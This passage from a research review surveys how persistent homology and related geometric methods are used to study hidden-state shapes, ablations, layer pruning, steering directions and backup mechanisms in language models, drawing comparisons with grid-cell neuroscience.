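They made this change in three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, setting the earlier token's count six characters lower to keep the two counts consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. This is stronger evidence than the ablation provided that position on the curve represents the count. The altered state is also close to states the model normally produces, so spoofing is less of a concern than with zero ablation.

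Many attention heads each contribute part of the curve's curvature, because no single head's output varies enough to produce all of it. Ablating one head would therefore probably distort the curve rather than remove it.

The distortion may also be hard to detect far from the ablated layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports that removing its position subspace changed the attention patterns of later heads mainly in the next layer, and that the effect faded with depth.

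### Following loops from layer to layer

An ordinary barcode describes one layer at a time. Zigzag persistence follows holes through a sequence of layers. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, applied it to clouds of last-token hidden states, with one point per prompt:

1. At each layer, join every point to its four nearest neighbours and fill every fully joined group of up to five points.
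2. Between neighbouring layers, insert a complex that contains only the simplices found in both.
3. Record the layers at which each hole appears and disappears.

The resulting sequence alternately loses and gains simplices:

K₁ ⊇ K₁ ∩ K₂ ⊆ K₂ ⊇ K₂ ∩ K₃ ⊆ K₃ …

The bars therefore measure depth in the network instead of distance between points. A loop continues into the next layer if the simplices the two layers share contain a version of it that neither layer fills.

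Zigzag persistence can reveal changes that counting loops would miss. Suppose the seven weekdays are represented with two frequencies. Removing the first-frequency plane replaces the ring in calendar order with one that joins days three steps apart. If we join each day to its two nearest neighbours, the two rings share no edges, so zigzag persistence shows that one loop ended and another began. The method would therefore suit comparing a layer with its ablated version, but Gardinazzi and colleagues used it to compare the layers of intact models.

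They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which all have 32 layers, using 16 sets of 500 prompts. Their main measure, inter-layer persistence, is the share of loops at layer l₁ that survive to layer l₂:

Z(l₁, l₂) = loops present at l₁, l₂ and every layer in between / loops present at l₁

They then averaged this over l₂, with weights that favoured either nearby or distant layers. Most loops in the early layers were short-lived, and the longest-lasting loops appeared in the middle layers. The later layers made relatively few changes until the last two or three, which rearranged the prompts again.

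If a layer barely changes which prompts are close together, the model may not need it. To test this, Gardinazzi and colleagues removed blocks of five adjacent layers, which is equivalent to zero-ablating them. On Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, removing early layers reduced accuracy almost to chance. Removing layers after the middle lowered accuracy only slightly, but it fell again when the block came close to the end.

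They turned this into a pruning rule that removes every layer whose inter-layer persistence, weighted towards nearby layers, is within 10 per cent of the maximum. They compared it with two existing rules that remove the layers that change the hidden states least. One of these rules measures the change as an angle. They set the number of layers for these two rules to remove, and the two removed the same layers as each other. Each cell below gives the per cent accuracy of the intact model, the model pruned by persistence and the model pruned by similarity, in that order.

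| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (sentence endings) | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45.7 / 37.4 / 44.0 | 58.5 / 44.7 / 42.8 | 74.4 / 68.7 / 67.7 |
| Llama 3 | 65.1 / 53.4 / 53.4 | 61.4 / 41.6 / 41.6 | 77.1 / 70.0 / 70.0 |
| Mistral | 62.4 / 53.2 / 38.2 | 62.8 / 36.7 / 34.5 | 77.4 / 66.5 / 63.8 |
| Pythia | not tested | 49.7 / 31.4 / 35.0 | 63.3 / 55.7 / 58.1 |

Pruning by persistence did better than the other method in five of the eleven comparisons, equally well in three and worse in three. But each model's scores all depend on the same choice of layers, so there are only four choices to compare. Choosing layers by persistence worked better in Mistral and worse in Pythia. The results were mixed in Llama 2, and the two methods did equally well in Llama 3. Neither method came close to preserving the models' full performance. Pruning by persistence lowered HellaSwag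 scores by 14 to 26 percentage points.

The persistence rule can also make an important layer look dispensable, because a layer can matter without changing the topology. If a layer rotated the whole cloud, for example, every point would keep its nearest neighbours and every loop would survive. But if that layer were removed, later layers would receive states in the wrong orientation.

In *Zigzag Persistence of Large Language Models Representations*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with Llama-3.1, OSS-20B and Phi-4. They again found rapid changes in early layers, a stable middle and a reorganisation before the output. Removing layers from high-persistence regions maintained performance on MMLU, although OSS-20B was more sensitive to pruning than the other two models.

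### Recovery after an ablation

A model may restore what an ablation removed. Looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times, are a clear example. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. It is trained to predict the next token from the hidden state at the end of every loop, not only the last.

To find a direction for a word, they measured how small changes in a hidden state affect the state at a later target layer. Let J be the matrix of these effects, averaged over 1,000 texts, and let u be the vector that the model uses to score the word at the output. The word's direction is then

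d = Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖

One experiment on Ouro used ordinary directional ablation to remove the direction of a concept in the prompt that the answer depended on, then counted how many previously correct answers remained correct. Removing the direction from loops 2 to 4 left 71 per cent of the answers correct, while removing it only from loop 2 left all 42 correct. Removing the direction of an unrelated word never changed an answer.

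A related experiment shows how the answers could survive. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another in loop 2 only and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. When it didn't, the new answer typically ranked seventh among all possible tokens at the end of loop 2 but fell to 44th by loop 4, while the original answer returned to first. The later loops had rederived the original content from the rest of the context.

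This recovery has limits. When Wang and Reid removed ten directions from loop 2, only 6 of the 42 answers remained intact. For each layer and token, they chose the ten word directions that best reconstructed the hidden state. As a control, they removed ten directions belonging to random words, which left 87 to 97 per cent of answers intact across the three models they tested. They conclude that the damage came from losing this particular subspace, not from losing any ten dimensions. However, the control probably removed much less of each hidden state.

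An answer may also survive because the ablation removed the wrong direction. Huginn-0125, another looped transformer, repeated a block of four layers 16 times in this experiment. Removing ten directions in the last few repetitions left none of 28 answers correct, but removing them a few repetitions earlier left 27 correct. The model receives its input again at every repetition, so it could have restored the lost content. But Wang and Reid also found that a word's direction is valid only within about two repetitions of the layer for which they computed it, so the earlier ablation may have missed the content that later repetitions used.

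Standard transformers can compensate too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer increased its effect on the output, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Some later feed-forward layers normally counteract the ablated layer's contribution, and they counteracted it less when it was reduced. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training, so dropout cannot explain the compensation.

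*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to search for such backups. Suppose an experimenter has already removed a set of components S. For each remaining component u, the method compares the effect of ablating u with and without S in place:

Δ_u(S) = δz_(u|S) − δz_u

Here δz is the change in the model's output scores. A backup may have little effect in the intact model but a large one once S is ablated. The same comparison would work with barcodes. If a loop survives the ablation of one head, also ablating a second head can show whether the second was preserving the loop.

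None of these studies measured topology, so they don't show whether a circle would return along with the correct answer.

### Structure that a model seems not to need

Hidden states often contain information that researchers can read but the model doesn't appear to use. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on balanced sequences of brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, a transformer must find the most recent bracket that is still open, known as the top of the stack.

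The researchers also decoded the depth, which is the number of open brackets, and the distance between two brackets in the tree formed by their nesting. For the distance, they fitted a matrix B so that ‖Bh_i − Bh_j‖, where h_i is the hidden state at bracket i, approximated the number of steps between brackets i and j in the tree. If the fit were exact, the Vietoris–Rips complex of the points Bh_i would have no loops or cavities at any scale, because tree distances never produce them. But the correlation between the fitted and true distances was only 0.35, compared with 0.67 for depth, so the hidden states followed the tree loosely.

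They then removed the distance subspace from hidden states with 64 dimensions and compared the change in accuracy with that from random subspaces.

| Dimensions removed | Distance subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | −19.7 points |
| 8 | −1.5 points | −48.5 points |
| 32 | −45.8 points | −75.1 points |

In large models, targeted ablations usually do more damage than random ones, but in this small model random ablations did more. One reason is that two random directions make up 3 per cent of a 64-dimensional space, a much larger share than in a large model. Removing the depth directions also had little effect. By contrast, blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to the top of the stack lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points in the harder versions of the task, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link.

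The networks seem to have used depth or distance at least sometimes. An attention head computes where to attend by comparing one token's query vector with other tokens' key vectors. When Sharma and colleagues removed the decoded directions from the queries and keys, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on the number of dimensions. They conclude that the directions help the head find the bracket.

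Timing may explain the different results. The researchers decoded depth and distance from the output of the last layer. If they also removed the directions there, the attention head had already found the bracket by then. This explanation fits another experiment, in which they changed an opening bracket so that the network gave a wrong answer, then copied in hidden states from the original sequence at the closing bracket's position. Copying them before the second layer's attention almost never restored the correct answer, while copying them afterwards always did. Similarly, if removing a loop at one layer leaves accuracy unchanged, earlier layers may already have used it.

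Networks trained on the same task don't always use the same layer. One additional bracket network performed the search in its first layer instead of its second. Sharma and colleagues saw similar variation when they trained four networks to match a verb to its subject in simple English sentences. Blocking one attention link in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of the networks, but in the fourth they had to block the link in both layers. An ablation's effect on one network's topology may therefore not carry over to another.

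### Hub neurons

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, use "topology" to mean a graph of correlated neurons. In their study, a neuron is a single coordinate of the hidden state. As the model reads a text, each neuron produces a series of values, one per token. The connection between two neurons is the correlation between their series:

a_ij = correlation of neuron i and neuron j over the tokens of the text

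The organoid study also treated neurons as points and compared their activity over time, but it counted loops, whereas Zheng and colleagues looked for hubs, the neurons with the strongest overall connections. In two Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 of the top 50 hubs remained hubs in every text.

They then set 1 per cent of the neurons in a middle layer to zero in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Disabling random neurons lowered accuracy on MMLU by less than 1 per cent, and disabling those with the highest activations lowered it by at least 20 per cent. Disabling hubs lowered it most in every model, by 45.4 per cent in the smallest and 69.8 per cent in the largest. These figures are probably relative to each model's original accuracy, which would leave all five close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four choices.

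The result shows that the models depend heavily on these neurons, but not that the connections themselves matter, because zeroing a neuron removes its own signal as well as its correlations with others. Hubs may carry more of the information that later layers need. The comparison with highly active neurons only partly addresses this, since it doesn't match the amount of variance removed. When ablation reduces a model to guessing, we also learn little about what the hubs do.

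The same graph was useful for choosing which neurons to prune. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, disabling the least connected 10 per cent of neurons in a middle layer lowered accuracy by 2.9 per cent. With 25 per cent disabled, accuracy was still over 51 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for WANDA, an existing method based on activations.

Hubs depend on the choice of coordinates, unlike a Euclidean barcode of hidden states, so we can't infer from these findings how the ablation would change the barcode.

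### Using topology to choose an intervention

Researchers have also used topology to decide where to intervene. A steering vector is often the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of prompts, of which only the first elicits a certain behavior. If the first group consists of several clusters, its average may represent none of them well. Guérand and Nguyen (2026), in *Topological Steering*, use H0 to build the vector from individual clusters instead:

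1. Project both groups onto the same 32 principal components and compute a barcode for each.
2. Match the two persistence diagrams and keep the long bars from the first group that have no close counterpart in the second.
3. For each of these bars, take the cluster as it was just before it merged with another, and subtract the average of the nearest points in the second group.
4. Add up these differences, giving more weight to long bars, poor matches and directions that separate the points well.

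The same clusters could have come from single-linkage clustering, a standard method that repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, because H0 records exactly these merges. The distinctly topological step is comparing the two diagrams to choose among the clusters.

To test a direction, the researchers projected new hidden states onto it and divided the difference between the two groups' means by the standard deviation of all the projections together.

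| Model | Difference of averages | Topological direction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.499 | 1.249 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.948 | 1.966 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.981 | 1.987 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.977 | 1.983 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.974 | 1.979 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.972 | 1.974 | 0.001 |

The gains were tiny in five of the six models, partly because there was little room for improvement. If the groups are equally large, D is the difference between their means and W is the variance within each group, the score is

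D / √(W + D²/4)

which can never exceed 2. The ordinary direction already scored above 1.94 in those five models. Guérand and Nguyen also tried 13 layers per model and reported the one with the largest gain on the test prompts. Even a method with no real advantage would tend to show a small gain when selected this way.

Gemma was the exception, as the ordinary direction separated its groups poorly. That would be expected if averaging had mixed several clusters, but the scores alone don't establish this. Guérand and Nguyen caution against comparing scores between models and don't claim to outperform carefully tuned geometric methods. Steering with the topological direction changed the models' behavior, but Guérand and Nguyen compared the steered models with unsteered ones, so the result doesn't show that topology made the steering more effective.

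The similarly named TOPOSTEER uses H0 to choose the layer instead of the direction.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) proposes describing a concept with a persistence diagram. It uses a lower-star filtration, in which a function f assigns a number to each vertex of a complex, and a simplex enters when the threshold reaches the highest value among its vertices. The bars show how regions where f is low appear and merge as the threshold rises, rather than how points connect as the distance grows.

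Each birth and death in such a diagram is the value of f at a particular point. Gradient-based optimisation can therefore adjust f to lengthen or shorten a chosen bar, which would let an experimenter specify an intervention by the topological feature it should change. The paper also proves that the representation is stable and doesn't depend on how one parameterises the hidden states.

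## What do these measurements say about how a model is organised inside?

Suppose the hidden states for weekdays give a long H1 bar, and the bar disappears after an ablation. The barcode on its own can support only the claim that a loop exists. It takes further evidence to show that the ablated part carries the loop, more to show that the model uses it, and still more to show that the model's knowledge of time is organised around it.

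### Does the loop exist?

A long bar is good evidence of a loop if it outlasts the bars of random point clouds with the same covariance, and if it reappears with new prompts and other reasonable distance measures. The experimenter should also check which inputs lie on the loop. Damrich and colleagues made this kind of check on measurements of gene activity in single cells, where biology predicts a loop, usually the cycle of cell division. In several cases, the longest bar belonged to a loop that was probably not the biological one.

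Identifying the whole space is harder, because different spaces can have the same Betti numbers. A torus has one piece, two loops and one cavity, so its Betti numbers are (1, 2, 1). So are those of a sphere with two separate loops attached at a point. On the torus, two cyclic quantities can take every combination of values, whereas a point on the other shape can move round only one loop at a time. If a model represented both the day and the hour, a torus would mean that it represents every combination of the two, while the other shape could come from two unrelated circles and a cavity elsewhere in the cloud.

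Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025), in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*, distinguish the two shapes by their cup length. The calculation describes each loop by a cut, a set of edges that any path once round the loop crosses an odd number of times. Let α be 1 on the edges of one cut and 0 on all others, and let β do the same for another cut. For a triangle whose corners come in the fixed order a, b, c, the cup product is

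(α ⌣ β)[a, b, c] = α[a, b] · β[b, c]

The product is trivial if we can give each edge a number so that the three numbers around every triangle add up, modulo 2, to the product's value on that triangle. Cup length is the largest number of loops, cavities or higher-dimensional holes whose product is not trivial. On a torus, a cut around the tube and a cut along the ring cross once, and no deformation removes the crossing, so the cup length is 2. On the sphere with two loops, each cut is a single edge of its own loop, so the cuts never meet and the cup length is 1.

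Ivshina and colleagues prove that if a closed, connected, orientable surface has two independent loops with a nontrivial product, it is a torus or several tori joined together. Orientability is needed because a Klein bottle also has Betti numbers (1, 2, 1) and cup length 2 in arithmetic modulo 2, which their program uses. A cup length of 2 therefore rules out the sphere with two loops, but it doesn't establish a torus without assumptions about the surface.

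Ivshina and colleagues applied the method to grid cells, neurons that each fire when a rat is at any of the places in a repeating hexagonal pattern. Because the pattern repeats in two directions, the joint activity of many such cells should form a torus. In 2022, Gardner and colleagues had found the numbers of long bars expected of a torus in 24 of 27 sets of recordings. Ivshina and colleagues found a cup length of 2 in 17 of the 27.

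Two of the ten failures had the right number of long bars, but the cavity appeared only after the longest-lasting loop disappeared. Such a cavity can be an artefact of the Vietoris–Rips construction, as it is for six points on a circle, so counting long bars can be misleading. The other eight had noisier barcodes, possibly because the recordings contained too few cells or a mixture of cell types. These eight failures are weak evidence against a torus, because noise can hide a real torus. On an artificial torus with strong noise, the method succeeded in none of five trials with 150 sampled points, one of five with 200, and four of five with 250.

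### How dimension and sampling distort the shape

Adding coordinates to data can obscure its true shape or make it clearer, depending on the signal. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* considers a signal that stays within a few coordinates. It proves that if the number of points stays fixed while noise enters more and more coordinates, the measured diagram moves far away from the true one. Sansford and colleagues prove that additional coordinates can make the true shape clearer when the signal can spread over all of them and grow along with the noise.

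A circle of radius 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.25 added to every coordinate, illustrates the difference. The last two columns give the squared distance that noise alone creates between two points that start at the same place on the circle.

| Setting | Squared distance across the circle | Noise, average | Noise, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dimensions, circle in two of them | 4 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
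| 1,000 dimensions, circle in two of them | 4 | 125 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 dimensions, circle enlarged and spread over all of them | 80 | 125 | 5.6 |

The average noise does limited harm because it adds the same amount to the distance between every pair, leaving the order of the distances unchanged. The variation between pairs hides the loop. This variation exceeds the width of the circle in the second row but is small by comparison in the third.

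Sansford and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of dimension. The ambient intrinsic dimension measures how evenly the variance is spread:

p_int = tr(Σ) / ‖Σ‖

where Σ is the covariance matrix of a data point in their model, tr(Σ) the total variance and ‖Σ‖ the largest variance in any one direction. If a single direction holds half the variance, p_int is 2, however many coordinates there are. The correlation rank is the number of independent functions needed to describe how the states vary, which is four for a weekday circle with two frequencies. The latent intrinsic dimension is that of the shape itself, which is 1 for any circle.

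A persistence diagram can recover the true topology, apart from a remaining error due to noise, if the sample covers the shape well and p_int is much larger than ln n, where n is the number of points. For 750 points, ln n is only 6.6, so the number of dimensions need not exceed the number of points. The condition on p_int is sufficient but not necessary, since a flat circle without noise has a p_int of at most 2 and still gives a clear loop. The theory also assumes that the data points are mixtures of independent random functions plus noise. This may not be true of a trained network's hidden states, so the theory is a useful guide for language models but doesn't guarantee anything about them.

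Reducing the number of dimensions before computing a persistence diagram helps if it removes noise and keeps the shape. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* analyses a version of principal component analysis that keeps as many components as the signal has dimensions and rescales them to equal spread. This stops the diagram from moving arbitrarily far from the true one. But the proof shows that, as the dimension grows, the diagram of the reduced data approaches that of reduced pure noise, so a loop in the signal may still be missing from the diagram.

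The visualisation methods UMAP and t-SNE, which place points in a plane so that near neighbours stay close, did well on Damrich and colleagues' noisy circle. However, a flat plot can't contain a cavity, and both methods can produce artefacts even without noise.

Directional ablation removes one dimension from the cloud, so it may reveal a loop that was already there but hidden by unrelated variation along the removed direction. To test this in a later layer, an experimenter can remove the same direction from the intact model's stored states at that layer. If the loop appears there too, the ablation probably revealed it rather than created it.

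The choice of inputs can also distort the result. Gardner and colleagues analysed the moments when the grid cells were most active. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that activity at randomly chosen moments in the same recordings looked much less like a torus. Selecting the tokens that most strongly activate a sparse autoencoder feature could similarly affect a language model's barcode.

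### What homology misses

Many shapes in language models have no holes. The character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku has two ends, and the surface that *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* describes for places is a saddle. Both have Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), the same as a line segment or a solid ball. Homology therefore doesn't detect their curvature or distinguish the curve from the surface.

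A barcode also doesn't record the order of points along a loop. The seven days of the week can go around a circle in 6!/2 = 360 orders, ignoring rotations and reflections. If the days are evenly spaced, all 360 orders give the same barcode, though only one matches the calendar.

Barcodes can also fail to distinguish trees with different shapes, such as a sequence and a branching hierarchy. For example, four points can form a chain, with each point one step from the next, or a star, with three points each one step from a central point. If we measure distance along the steps, both arrangements have the same barcode, with three H0 bars that end at 1 and one that never ends.

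Sansford and colleagues used a stricter test on the grid cells, checking whether the representation preserves distances as well as topology, a property called isometry. They estimated the lengths of the shortest paths through the neural data and compared them with path lengths in three models of the rat's surroundings: the open floor, one tile of the repeating pattern, and the same tile with opposite edges joined to make a torus. The torus gave the best linear fit. A similar test for weekdays could compare path lengths with the number of days between two dates. It would detect both order and spacing but, unlike a barcode, would require labels.

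### Which part carries the loop?

The points on a loop are inputs to the model, so the loop doesn't identify any attention head or unit. Different sets of inputs can also form loops around the same hole. *Minimal Cycle Representatives in Persistent Homology using Linear Programming* (2021) illustrates this with two different curves around one hole. Suppose a cloud contains 20 sentences for each day of the week, and at some scale every sentence is joined to all others for the same day and the neighbouring days. A loop can then pass through any one sentence per day, which gives 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, loops around the same hole.

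The shortest version is an obvious choice, but it can be hard to compute. *Persistent 1-Cycles* (2018) proves that finding the optimal loops for a barcode is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. It also offers a faster method that finds a useful substitute. *Harmonic Persistent Homology* (2021) instead looks for essential edges, which occur in every version of a loop. If all distances differ, the edge that closes the ring is always essential. In the weekday cloud, however, this edge may join the two closest sentences across the widest gap between days, in which case it would reflect the choice of sentences more than the model.

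Ablation can show that a loop depends on a part of the network, but some ablation results follow from geometry alone. For example, removing the plane that contains a flat circle always destroys the circle at that layer, whichever heads produced it. Attributing the loop to a head requires ablating the head itself and comparing the effect with that of ablating similar heads.

Even then, the result can be ambiguous because heads add their outputs together. Suppose one head writes the cosine of the day's angle and another writes the sine. Neither head's output contains a loop, but ablating either one destroys the circle. If both heads write the complete circle, ablating either one leaves a smaller circle, so neither seems to matter. An experimenter should therefore examine the heads' separate outputs and ablate them individually and together. Copying a head's output from a Monday prompt into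 a Thursday prompt would provide stronger evidence if it moved the hidden state round the circle towards Monday.

### Does the model use it?

To show that a model uses a loop, an experimenter has to move hidden states along the loop and predict how the output will change. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Feucht, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) fitted one manifold to the hidden states and another to the model's output probabilities. When they moved hidden states along the first manifold, the outputs followed the second. Moving the states in a straight line took them off the fitted manifold and produced unnatural outputs.

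A straight path between two points on the weekday circle can pass through an empty region. Halfway along the line from Monday to Thursday, the state is only 0.22 of a radius from the centre, far from the state for any day. A method that follows the circle avoids this region.

This is good evidence that the model's output depends on position along the shape. It doesn't show that the hole matters, because following an open arc would have the same advantage over cutting across it. To test whether the output depends on the loop being closed, one would have to move the state past the point where the cycle closes, such as from Sunday to Monday, and check that the output continues into the next week without going back through the previous one.

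A model may also use a loop for only part of a task. On calendar questions, for example, the weekday circle affects the answer, but the model does the addition in base 10. It is therefore safer to conclude that the model uses the circle to identify the starting day than that it calculates by moving round the circle.

### Is the model organised around it?

This claim means that the loop helps explain a whole family of computations. Research on grid cells shows how easy it is to infer too much from topology. Neuroscientists have taken the torus as evidence for a continuous attractor network, in which connections between cells keep their joint activity on the torus. But di Sarra and colleagues simulated 75 cells with no connections between them. Each fired at random, at a rate that depended on the rat's position and on a rhythm shared by all the cells. The barcodes closely resembled those of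 real recordings.

The resemblance was much weaker without the rhythm, when the cavity tended to appear only as the loops disappeared. In the real recordings, randomly shifting the spikes also destroyed the torus once the typical shift exceeded 103 to 484 milliseconds, depending on the group of cells, but the hexagonal firing patterns hardly changed. The simulation shows that the barcode can't establish that the brain contains an attractor network, because shared inputs can produce a similar shape. It doesn't rule out such a network, and it doesn't explain where the hexagonal patterns come from, since di Sarra and colleagues built them in.

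A language model's training text may play a similar role. The circle of months that Karkada and colleagues traced to word statistics remained even after they removed every sentence that mentions two months. They explain this by a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that also affects which other words appear. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* extends the theory to spheres and reproduces the sphere of stars and constellations found in language models. These shapes may therefore come from regularities in the text, whether or not the model has a special mechanism that depends on them.

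A model can still rely on a shape that has such an origin. But "a loop or cavity is not yet an explanation", as Bailey (2026) writes in *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems*. To show that a model is organised around a loop, researchers would need to find that the model uses the same loop in several tasks, and that intervening on the loop predictably changes its behaviour in all of them. The loop would also have to explain the results better than a simpler description, such as seven separate states.

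### Is topology worth using?

Persistent homology's main advantage is that it requires very little prior knowledge. *HOLE* (2025), which applies it to classifiers, points out that it needs only activation vectors and so works with any layer or architecture that produces them. The method doesn't need labels, and with Euclidean distance the choice of coordinates doesn't affect the result.

A linear probe, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates, requires more guesswork. Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a flat circle and a probe predicts the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday. Even without noise, the best fit explains only 66 per cent of the variance, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but are numbered 7 and 1. A probe for the sine and cosine of the day's angle would work perfectly, but the experimenter would have to suspect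 beforehand that the days form a circle.

*HOLE* also lists robustness to noise as an advantage, but that robustness holds only for small changes in distance. When Damrich and colleagues used Euclidean distance, they could no longer find their noisy circle in more than about 30 dimensions.

Persistent homology can also detect changes that a coarse behavioral test misses. Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned three models that had not previously been trained to follow instructions. The models' refusal rates on harmful prompts stayed at about 2 to 3 per cent while their barcodes changed. A more sensitive measure of behavior, based on next-token probabilities, also changed, and the topological change peaked at the same time or slightly earlier.

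Simpler geometric methods are often enough when an experimenter already suspects a particular shape. Researchers found both the weekday circle and the character-counting curve without needing a barcode. They averaged or plotted hidden states, then moved the states to test the shapes' influence.

A barcode would probably have added little to *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which studied Llama 3.2 as it read long series of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions approached the true distribution, and the hidden states lay on curved manifolds. When the average suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the predicted average adapted quickly, while the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. Averages and spreads each vary over an interval, so if every combination has its own position, they form a surface without holes. Homology would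 show only a single piece, whereas the geometry was detailed enough to use in designing interventions.

The case for topology is therefore strongest when nobody knows what shape to expect, or when a change affects the whole point cloud. Even then, its value for finding new concepts in language models is mostly unproven, since the automated search for circles in GPT-2 missed even the circle formed by the weekdays.

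### From small models to larger ones

Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most a few billion parameters. Shapes that follow from the statistics of language are the most likely to also appear in larger models, because those models learn from similar text. The weekday circle, for example, appears in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Changes in topology are harder to extrapolate. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, the early burst of change during fine-tuning peaked sooner in the models with 3.8 and 7 billion parameters than in the two with about 1 billion. But the direction of change didn't follow size. The entropy of the H0 bars fell in the three models without earlier instruction training, which included both the smallest and the largest. It rose in Phi-3-mini, the only one that already had such training. Someone comparing only TinyLlama and Phi-3-mini could have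 mistaken this difference for an effect of size. The earlier instruction training may explain it, but only one model had that training, so the cause could also be something else about Phi-3-mini.

The effects of ablating particular heads are the results least likely to hold in larger models. Even small networks trained on the same task differ in which layer performs the computation, and a larger model has more heads that could supply the same information. A loop that depends on one head in a small model could therefore depend on dozens in a larger one.
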